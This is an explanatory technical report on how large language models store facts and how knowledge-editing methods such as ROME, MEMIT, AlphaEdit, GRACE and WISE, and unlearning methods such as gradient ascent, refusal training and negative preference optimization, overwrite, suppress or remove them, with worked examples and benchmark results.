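# Editing and unlearning as ways to correct or remove knowledge in large language models

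## How a language model stores facts, and three reasons to change them

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and it learns facts in the process. A model that has processed enough pages about France will complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" without using an encyclopedia or search engine. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state or use from its weights alone. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) contrasts parametric knowledge with external data sources, which add retrieval overhead.

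Some of what a model learns this way is false or goes out of date, some concerns people who want it removed, and some could help an attacker. A developer could retrain the model from scratch on cleaner text, but for a large model that is slow and very expensive. Developers can instead try to change the finished model, using one of two families of methods. Knowledge editing changes the model so that chosen questions get a new, specified answer. Unlearning changes it so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. What either can achieve depends a good deal on how the model stores facts.

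### From a prompt to an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares such a vector to a longitude and latitude. The vector gives the word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "cat" and "dog" lie close together. Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a vector for Rome.

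The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that several of the studies below use, has 32 of them. At each token's position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

In practice, attention adds its output to the residual stream first, and the MLP then takes the updated stream as input. Because layers only add to the stream, a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. A model can therefore compute an answer in its middle layers and still not output it.

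Attention moves information between positions. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts the next token from the last position, "in", whose starting vector contains no information about the tower. Attention assigns a weight to each earlier position and brings a weighted mix of their contents to the last position, so information from "Eiffel Tower" can be used in the prediction.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 14,336 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B and so about 459,000 in the whole model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as a single unit in the MLP's intermediate layer whose output is one number, its activation. The neuron computes this number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the product back to the stream. For a layer with n neurons,

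MLP(x) = a₁(x)·w₁ + a₂(x)·w₂ + … + aₙ(x)·wₙ

where x is the stream, each a is an activation and each w is a neuron's fixed output vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The prompt determines how hard the neuron pushes, and in some cases whether it pushes forwards or backwards, but the line along which it pushes stays the same.

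The formula also shows the difference between weights and activations. The w's are weights, as are the numbers inside each a that determine when a neuron fires. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations exist only as the model processes a particular text. Researchers can change either. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic let the public talk to a version of its model Claude that brought every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. As Lee describes it, Anthropic had added a vector for the bridge to the model's internal representation of every word. This changes activations, so the old behaviour returns when the addition stops. Editing and unlearning methods mostly change weights, so any copy of the edited model includes the change.

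After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

The model ranks every possible next token by probability, with "Paris" at the top, and some procedure then picks from that ranking. An answer that drops from first place to second no longer appears in ordinary conversation, but anyone who can see the probabilities can still find it.

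Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. For each example, the training program computes a loss, usually −log p(correct token), calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss. The most targeted edits add one calculated correction, a rank-one matrix, to the weights of a single MLP layer instead of repeatedly adjusting the whole model.

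### Where the fact is

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). Unlike a database, a language model does not store that triple in a row that someone could change or delete.

A toy calculation illustrates what the model has instead. Suppose one group of components adds 2 to the score of everything associated with the tower, including "Paris" and "iron", while another responds to the words "is in" by adding 2 to the score of every city. With only three candidates, "Paris" scores 4, and "iron" and "Rome" score 2 each. The formula above gives "Paris" a probability of 79 per cent, although neither group raises the score of "Paris" alone. Without the first group's contribution, "Paris" and "Rome" tie at 47 per cent each, and "iron" falls to 6 per cent.

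The numbers are invented, but studies have found this pattern in real models. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up and reinforce the correct answer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs to get from an entity to one of its attributes. They used patching, which replaces internal vectors at chosen layers to test whether the model still gives the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the necessary layers were often not adjacent. Retrieval was also redundant, so blocking one route to "Paris" may not block the answer.

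Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, switched off individual neurons to make a model get facts wrong, and usually had to switch off many. According to a Chinese press account of the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), dislodging the answer meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 test facts, and the probability of the right answer fell gradually as more neurons were changed. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fact can be spread across dozens or hundreds of neurons and still occupy a small part of the network, since 273 neurons are about 0.06 per cent of the total in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

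According to 凤凰网, when the researchers intervened on the neurons that supported "García Márquez" as the answer to who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered "Borges" instead. The toy calculation would lead us to expect this, because removing the contribution specific to the novel leaves whatever pointed to famous Latin American writers, and another name then scores highest. The press account adds that the study offers this as a possible source of some hallucinations, which are fluent false statements. This is a problem for anyone trying to delete a fact, because the model can give a plausible wrong answer in its place.

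The neurons can still be interpreted. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons behind a fact generally represent related concepts, and that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, reached a compatible view using a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others.

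But a neuron with one role can still serve many facts. Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which pushes the model towards the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools also removes some of the support for an answer about the New Testament. The neurons behind "Paris" are probably shared in the same way, by facts about the Louvre, the Treaty of Versailles and many other things. Finding the neurons that carry a fact has become easier, but that doesn't mean the fact can be removed without affecting others.

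### Three jobs

People want to change a model's knowledge for very different reasons, and a method that works well for one purpose may be useless for another.

The mildest reason to change a fact is correction. A company may have changed its chief executive, or the model may have learned something false. The developer knows the right answer and wants the model to give it. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer, also gives it when the question is reworded (generalisation), and keeps its unrelated answers the same (locality). Researchers often test with false targets such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", because a model is unlikely to have learned that from ordinary text, so any answer of "Rome" must come from the edit. The edited model should place the tower in Rome however the question is worded, and its answers about the Colosseum should not change. It matters little whether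 some trace of "Paris" remains in the weights, as long as it does not appear in the model's answers.

Erasure differs from correction because there is no better answer to put in. A person may want their address removed from the model, or a publisher may want a novel removed. Inc. Russia mentions companies that trained a model on internal documents and later have to remove trade secrets, personal data or material whose licence has expired. Substituting another answer would be a failure here and could cause harm, since a model that replaces one private address with another could send strangers to someone else's home. On a strict reading, erasure succeeds when the model ends up like a reference model that never trained on the material. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights to rectification and erasure, which match correction and erasure in models fairly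 well, though the law was not written with model weights in mind.

The third job is to deny users a hazardous capability, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes unlearning as a way to make a model forget dangerous material without losing its other abilities. This is harder than erasing an address for two reasons. First, somebody may be trying to recover the knowledge, and if the model is open-weight, that person can download its weights and inspect and retrain it at leisure. Second, nobody can supply a complete list of the texts that would help an attacker, whereas a publisher can supply the novel it wants removed. Developers therefore train with a forget set, a collection of examples that represents all the dangerous material, and a retain set, which represents what should stay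 unchanged.

It is also hard to tell when dangerous knowledge has been removed. The usual test is a set of exam questions on the dangerous subject, but as Infobae notes, a low score does not by itself prove that a model has forgotten anything. Conversely, a model that still ranks the right answer first may be of no practical use to an attacker. The exam is only an indirect measure of what matters, which is whether the model would materially help someone do harm.

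Some developers try to avoid the problem when they first train a model. Anthropic has experimented with filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its models' training data, and with a training method that confines dual-use knowledge to modules that an operator can switch on or off. This report does not count such methods as editing or unlearning because they shape the model while it learns and cannot change one that has already been trained.

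### Overwriting, suppressing and removing

Three words will carry much of what follows, and writers on the subject often use them as if they meant the same.

Overwriting replaces one answer with another specified answer. Suppression stops knowledge from reaching the output, whether or not it remains in the weights. Removal leaves the model no better able to give or regain the knowledge than a model that never learned it.

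Suppose a developer has changed a model so that it now answers "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" with "I don't know". The developer could have done this with an edit, because the edit target, the new answer that an edit is meant to produce, can be any string of words, whether "Rome" or a refusal. The edit would have replaced "Paris" with "I don't know" for this question, and perhaps for no other. The model might still answer "Paris" when asked "Which city should I visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?"

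Suppression could produce the same reply. The middle layers might still raise the score of "Paris" as before, while a late layer adds an opposite vector that lowers it again. Rewording the question might not recover the answer, but someone who read the residual stream halfway through the layers could find it, and a little further training might undo the suppression.

Or the knowledge might be gone, and the model says "I don't know" for the same reason that it would say so about a water tower in a village nobody has written about. Even then the probability of "Paris" need not be zero. "Eiffel" is a name with strong French connections, Paris is the French city that turns up most in text, and a model that had never met the tower could make a decent guess. Removal asks only that the treated model do no better than that one. (How to state this precisely, and how to test it without a never-trained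 model to compare against, is a harder matter.)

The reply is identical in all three cases, so a user cannot tell from it which has occurred. The cases can also overlap. "Overwrite" describes what the developer put in, whereas "suppress" and "remove" describe what happened to the old knowledge, so an edit that installs "I don't know" may well leave "Paris" suppressed rather than removed. Suppression is usually good enough for a correction. It might also be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and wants to deny users a hazardous capability, provided that it holds up against determined questioning. It is much less adequate for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights also downloads whatever knowledge they still contain.

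## Overwriting a fact: how targeted weight edits work

Developers can calculate how to overwrite a fact because they choose the new answer in advance. If one layer supplies "Paris" whenever the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, they can work out a change to that layer's weights that makes it supply "Rome" and disturbs everything else as little as possible. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea into Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), and many later editing methods build on it.

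### Finding the layer

ROME relies on a procedure called causal tracing to decide where to edit. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, answers "Seattle". The researchers run the model on this prompt three times. In the clean run they record every internal vector. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the last run they keep the noise but put back one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that vector carried information about the answer. The measure is

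indirect effect = p(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − p(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the MLPs' output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's output recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries this information to the end of the prompt.

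### Writing a new value

An MLP has two weight matrices. One determines how strongly each neuron fires, and the other, W, turns those activations into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. If k is the list of activations, the sum of neuron outputs in the previous section becomes simply

MLP output = Wk

with each neuron's output vector as a column of W. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and the value v = Wk is what the layer then adds about the tower. Unlike a real lookup table, the same matrix serves every key, so a change made for one subject can alter the values of others.

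The edit needs a key k* for the subject and a new value v*. To get k*, ROME averages the activations for "Eiffel Tower" over 50 short random texts that end in the name, because the activations vary a little with the words before it. To find v*, it holds the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome". The search also penalises any change in what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. The rest of the network runs as usual during the search, so v* has to be strong enough to outweigh any support for "Paris" from elsewhere.

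ROME then looks for a new matrix W′ that gives exactly v* for k* and otherwise keeps the old keys and values matched as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. This problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the layer's existing keys. C records which neurons tend to fire together and how strongly, and the researchers estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the difference between the desired value v* and the layer's current output, divided by a number that makes the edited layer output exactly v*. A column multiplied by a row gives a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row.

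For any other key k, the new layer gives

W′k = Wk + Λ × ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk)

The last bracket is a single number that measures the overlap between k and the edited key. C⁻¹ reduces the overlap in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The more a subject's key overlaps with the edited key, the more its value changes along with the tower's, and with no overlap it stays the same.

### An example with two neurons

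Suppose a layer has two neurons and outputs two numbers, the first a push towards "Paris" and the second a push towards "Rome". Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0), so its value is also (1, 0), which pushes only towards "Paris". The Colosseum has the key and value (0, 1), and a hotel chain with branches in both cities has the key and value (0.6, 0.8).

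To move the tower to Rome, the developer sets v* = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The change to the matrix has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the new matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The tower's value is now (0, 1). The Colosseum's key does not overlap with the tower's, so its value stays at (0, 1). The hotel chain's overlap is 0.6, so its value shifts by 0.6 × (−1, 1), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). The edit has unintentionally removed the chain's connection with Paris.

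*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects chosen keys by restricting the change to directions at right angles to those keys, called their null space. With the hotel chain's key protected, the only direction left is (0.8, −0.6). The matrix P that projects onto this direction has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and it turns the tower's key into (0.64, −0.48). Dividing by 0.64, so that the edit still reaches its target, gives (1, −0.75). The change to the weights is now the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, −0.75), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25).

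| Subject | Key | Value before | After the plain edit | After the projected edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Hotel chain | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The edit holds and the hotel chain is back where it started, but the weight change is 1.25 times as large, since the row (1, −0.75) has length 1.25 where (1, 0) had length 1. The Colosseum, which the plain edit left alone, now points mostly to Paris. Protecting it as well would leave no free direction in two dimensions, and no edit would be possible. (The arithmetic leaves out a penalty on the size of the change that AlphaEdit also applies. In an example this small, the penalty would stop the edit well short of its target.)

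Real layers are much larger, with 14,336 neurons each in a model like Llama-3.1-8B. But Fang and colleagues protect a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, so hardly any direction is completely unused. They therefore count a direction as free if the sampled keys use it very little. This makes the mathematical guarantee approximate in practice, and it doesn't cover facts whose keys the sample fails to represent.

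### How well a single edit works

Researchers score an edit on success (also called efficacy or reliability), generalisation to reworded questions, and locality (also called specificity). The definitions vary in strictness. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the edited model to match the original exactly on unrelated questions. It also extends generalisation to answers that follow logically from the new fact, which is a much harder test than rewording.

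Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to test edits that install false facts. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. To test locality, they used neighbouring subjects that share the old answer. If an edit places the Space Needle in another city, for example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. This test is more demanding than asking about random facts. On zsRE, an older question-answering dataset that draws its unrelated questions at random, even crude fine-tuning barely lowered the locality score.

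On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded in nearly all of 7,500 cases. The new answer was also more probable than the true one on 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, against 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME on success but kept only 40.4 per cent of neighbours right. In a test that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two older editing methods also made the model describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist. ROME avoided that error, but the model it edited went on to say that Curie invented the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

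### Whether the edit changes the stored fact

These results seem to support the idea that tracing finds where a fact is stored and the edit rewrites it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly, and then edited each fact at several layers. If the idea is right, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

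Tracing a fact to a layer does not predict how well editing that layer will work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor usually edit, but edits to the usual layers still worked.

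The 94.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because ROME raised the new answer's probability almost as far as possible at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods, where success varied more, and with other goals, such as lowering the probability of the true answer without installing a new one. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation. The facts they tested were short English statements, and their models had at most 6 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

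Tracing is still informative about how a model recalls facts. Meng and colleagues used it to single out the last token of the subject's name, and edits do work better there than at other tokens. They also found that edits generalise best in the middle layers on average, which is compatible with tracing's failure to identify the best layer for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

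This undermines the claim that an edit changes a single stored fact. ROME replaces the value that one matrix gives for one key, but the residual stream adds up contributions from every layer. The work on factual recall described in the previous section found that several of these contributions usually support the same answer. An edit can succeed by adding a contribution to "Rome" that outweighs all those to "Paris". A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that "Paris" was stored in the edited layer, and no evidence that the other contributions to "Paris" have gone.

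### Many edits

Developers who update a model usually need to change more than one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT edits a range of layers, which in GPT-J is layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after the last of these layers. It then changes the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

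Within each layer, the update for a whole batch of facts is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to W, K₁ contains the keys of the new facts as columns, R contains the gaps between the values wanted and the current ones, and C₀ stands for the old keys, multiplied by a weight that determines how much they count. ROME forces its one edit to land exactly, whereas MEMIT balances new facts against old ones. In the example with two neurons, taking C₀ as the identity, MEMIT would move the tower only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the hotel chain to (0.3, 1.1) instead of (0, 1.4).

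After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in a single batch, MEMIT scored 98.9 per cent on success, 88.6 on rewording and 73.7 on neighbours. ROME, applied one fact after another, scored about 50 per cent on all three, which is chance level because each test compares two answers.

ROME fails at this scale because its equation guarantees only the newest edit, so every repair disturbs something else. Suppose the developer notices the damage to the hotel chain and makes a second edit to restore its value of (0.6, 0.8). That edit moves the tower from (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64), which undoes about a third of the first edit. It also moves the Colosseum to (0.48, 0.52), almost evenly split between the two cities.

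*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that a repeatedly edited model first loses earlier edits and other knowledge slowly, then breaks down abruptly. MEMIT has a longer gradual phase than ROME, but it also breaks down, at points where the edited layers suddenly move much further from their original weights. In tests on Llama-2-7B in *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), ROME's success score fell from 0.85 after one edit to 0.64 after 10, 0.23 after 100 and 0.01 after 1,000.

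AlphaEdit addresses this problem directly. It avoids the directions that the sampled facts use and also penalises changes to the values of facts edited earlier. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent on edit success and 94.2 on reworded prompts, against 65.7 and 64.7 for MEMIT, but its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 per cent before editing to 67.9. Scores on general language tasks held up through 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit therefore avoided the collapse, but it damaged related facts far more than the word "guarantee" suggests.

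Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same success, rewording and neighbour scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, success had fallen to between 48 and 49 per cent in all four models, again no better than chance. By 10,000 it had recovered to 98 per cent in GPT-J and 69 per cent in Llama-3-8B, but stayed near 48 per cent in the other two. They suggest that the free directions may run out at around 5,000 edits. That would not explain why GPT-J recovered, and they leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. Even if the recovery is real, Llama-3-8B lost much of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000.

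The method's success also depends on how a model is built. Its success rate was 99.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45 per cent on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a change to W no longer affects the stream in the simple way assumed in the equations. AlphaEdit also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but this result means little because the test barely separated right from wrong answers in that model even before editing.

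### Edits outside the original weights

Another way to avoid degrading the weights is to leave them unchanged. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the layer's input for a question the model got wrong, and training adjusts the value until it produces the right answer. When a new input falls within the radius of its nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as before. If a new edit falls close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the answers differ, it shrinks the radius and adds a new key.

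The radius determines how far an edit reaches. Suppose an entry has the key (1, 0) and a radius of 0.5. A reworded question with the input (0.9, 0.3) lies 0.32 away and gets the new answer. The input for the hotel chain, at (0.6, 0.8), lies 0.89 away and is unaffected, but the edit also misses any rewording that lands that far away. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GRACE scored 0.93 on success and a perfect 1.00 on locality after 1,000 edits, but only 0.08 on generalisation.

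Their own method, WISE, tries to improve generalisation by copying the matrix W of one fairly late layer and editing only the copy. For each question, a router measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's. If the difference exceeds the smallest one recorded for any edited question, the model uses the copy. To reduce conflicts between edits, WISE divides them into groups, trains a different random subset of the copied weights on each group and merges the results. After 1,000 edits it scored 0.77 on success, 0.72 on generalisation and 1.00 on locality.

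In-context editing neither changes the model's weights nor adds new ones. As *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines it, an editing prompt goes in front of the question, so that a model asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in answers with the new city. The prompt usually contains worked examples of how to apply a new fact, and a retrieval program can select them for each question. The model stays the same however many facts the developer changes, but each edited question requires a longer prompt. Hossain and Kagal (2025), who tried editors as unlearning tools in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that in-context editing leaves the original knowledge available to anyone with access to the model's internals. The same applies to GRACE and WISE, because anyone with the files can restore the original model by deleting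 GRACE's codebook or bypassing WISE's copy.

### What an edited model writes

Most of the scores so far come from tests in which the model never has to write a complete answer by itself. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct questions they had answered wrongly, then let them answer as they would in normal use. Averaged across six methods on Llama-2-7B, the edited models answered correctly 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent on the usual tests. Results varied widely between methods, with 61.1 per cent for a fine-tuning method called FT-M, 58.5 for ROME, 55.2 for MEMIT, 21.6 for WISE and 1.2 for GRACE.

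Much of the gap comes from two features of the usual tests. The first is teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model each word of the correct answer before it has to predict the next. If the target is "Horacio Coppola", the model sees "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola", even if it would have begun with another name. The second is that the tests cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have written next. For ROME, the cut-off matters more than teacher forcing. When Llama-3-8B generated its own answers to bare questions, ROME's success rate was 95.4 per cent with the cut-off and 47.8 per cent without it.

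Without the cut-off, edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, gave the date from the edit and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The first reply still contains the right name, so the lower scores may come partly from counting edits as failures even though they installed the fact. The second reply is wrong, but the old tests would have passed it.

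When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, success under normal generation fell to an average of 9.3 per cent across all six methods. FT-M kept 40.5 per cent but disrupted most unrelated answers, and the other five averaged only about 3 per cent. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no method reached 30 per cent in the batch experiments on Llama-3-8B. When MEMIT was applied in small batches, each new batch damaged the earlier ones and was itself less successful.

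Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or in-context editing, so their results don't show how well either would do. For AlphaEdit, the closest evidence is Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction, in which edited models wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits even though their success scores matched those in the original paper. The researchers found a fault in the published code for generating text and worked around it. This seemed to fix the problem in the unedited models, but the edited ones remained incoherent, and the researchers could not establish whether the edits or another fault in the code was the cause.

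## Suppressing knowledge: how unlearning methods train against it

An edit starts from a question and the answer that the developer wants. Unlearning usually starts from a body of text, such as a novel, someone's emails or several thousand papers on virology. The developer wants the model to behave as if it had never trained on that text, but nobody knows exactly what such a model would write without training one. There is therefore usually no new answer to install. Most methods train the model to do worse on the forget set, and combine this with a second term that limits the damage elsewhere:

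total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material. The retain loss, weighted by α, stays low as long as the model keeps its performance on the retain set. Methods differ mainly in how they define these two losses.

### Running training backwards

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed "simply negating the original training objective". Ordinary training lowers −log p for each token of a text. Gradient ascent raises it, which is the same as minimising

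forget loss = log p(y | x)

where x is the prompt and y the text to forget. They tried this on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, using 200-token passages that are fairly easy to extract from models trained on them. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced unseen text on average. The models forgot a few passages with little loss of general ability, but forgetting many at once did substantial damage. Working through them in smaller groups reduced the damage.

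Gradient ascent causes trouble because its training steps get stronger as the model forgets. Each step changes the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Ordinary training raises p towards 1, so the changes shrink as the model learns, but gradient ascent lowers p towards 0, so they grow. If "Paris" starts with a probability of 79 per cent, 1 − p is 0.21. Once the probability has fallen to 1 per cent, 1 − p is 0.99, nearly five times as large, although there is hardly anything left to forget. Log p also has no lower limit, so the training never reaches a minimum. The same weights are used for many facts, so continued training also damages the model's knowledge of other facts.

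In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. In one of their experiments, the model came closest to a reference model at the sixth training step, then rapidly moved away. A collapsed model writes gibberish, unlike a model that never saw the forget set, so gradient ascent eventually fails even at forgetting. Stopping early helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that developers could use to decide when to stop.

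### Holding the rest in place

The obvious repair is to add a retain loss. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of invented authors, gives two standard versions. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = average log p(forget set) − average log p(retain set)

The other version keeps the same forget loss but penalises any difference between the current model's predictions on the retain set and the original's. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

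KL = sum over tokens of p_original × log(p_original / p_current)

Suppose the original model answers a retained question about the author of the fourth Gospel with "John" at 60 per cent, "Luke" at 30 and "Mark" at 10, and unlearning shifts these to 90, 5 and 5. Under gradient difference, the retain loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11 because "John" is the correct answer, whereas the KL penalty rises from 0 to 0.36 because the predictions have changed. The KL penalty therefore keeps the model closer to its original predictions, including those that were wrong.

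Retain data helped in the *TOFU* experiments, but it didn't prevent the damage. Even with a retain loss, models began to write gibberish after only two passes through the forget set. One model trained with the KL penalty began an answer about an author's career sensibly and then repeated the word "running". This happens partly because the retain loss cannot fall below zero, while the forget loss can fall without limit, so a large enough drop in the forget loss can outweigh any rise in the retain loss. The retain set also protects only the knowledge it represents, and a developer working on a real model has to guess what to include.

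### Training towards "I don't know"

Refusal training does name a new answer. It pairs each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I do not know the answer", and trains on those pairs along with the retain set:

loss = −average log p(refusal | forget question) − average log p(retain set)

*TOFU* used 100 wordings of the refusal. Both terms of the loss have a minimum of zero, so training can converge instead of changing the model indefinitely. This method works much like an edit whose target is a refusal.

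Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to refuse in this way also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. They consider this tolerable if a developer only wants to block certain content, but not if the model should resemble one that never saw the forget set. A model that never saw it might well guess when asked about an unfamiliar author. Some developers instead train models on invented but plausible answers, which avoids the refusals but requires someone to write suitable replacements.

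### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, keeps the idea of pushing an answer down but reduces the push as the answer becomes less likely. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In unlearning, the text to forget serves as the rejected answer and there is no preferred one. Dropping the preferred half of the DPO loss gives

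NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the current probability of the answer divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss approaches zero as r does, so it cannot fall without limit.

To see the effect on training, differentiate the loss with respect to log r. This gives 2r^β / (1 + r^β). The original probability is fixed, so any change in log r is a change in log p, which is exactly what gradient ascent pushes down. Therefore

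NPO step = 2r^β / (1 + r^β) × gradient-ascent step

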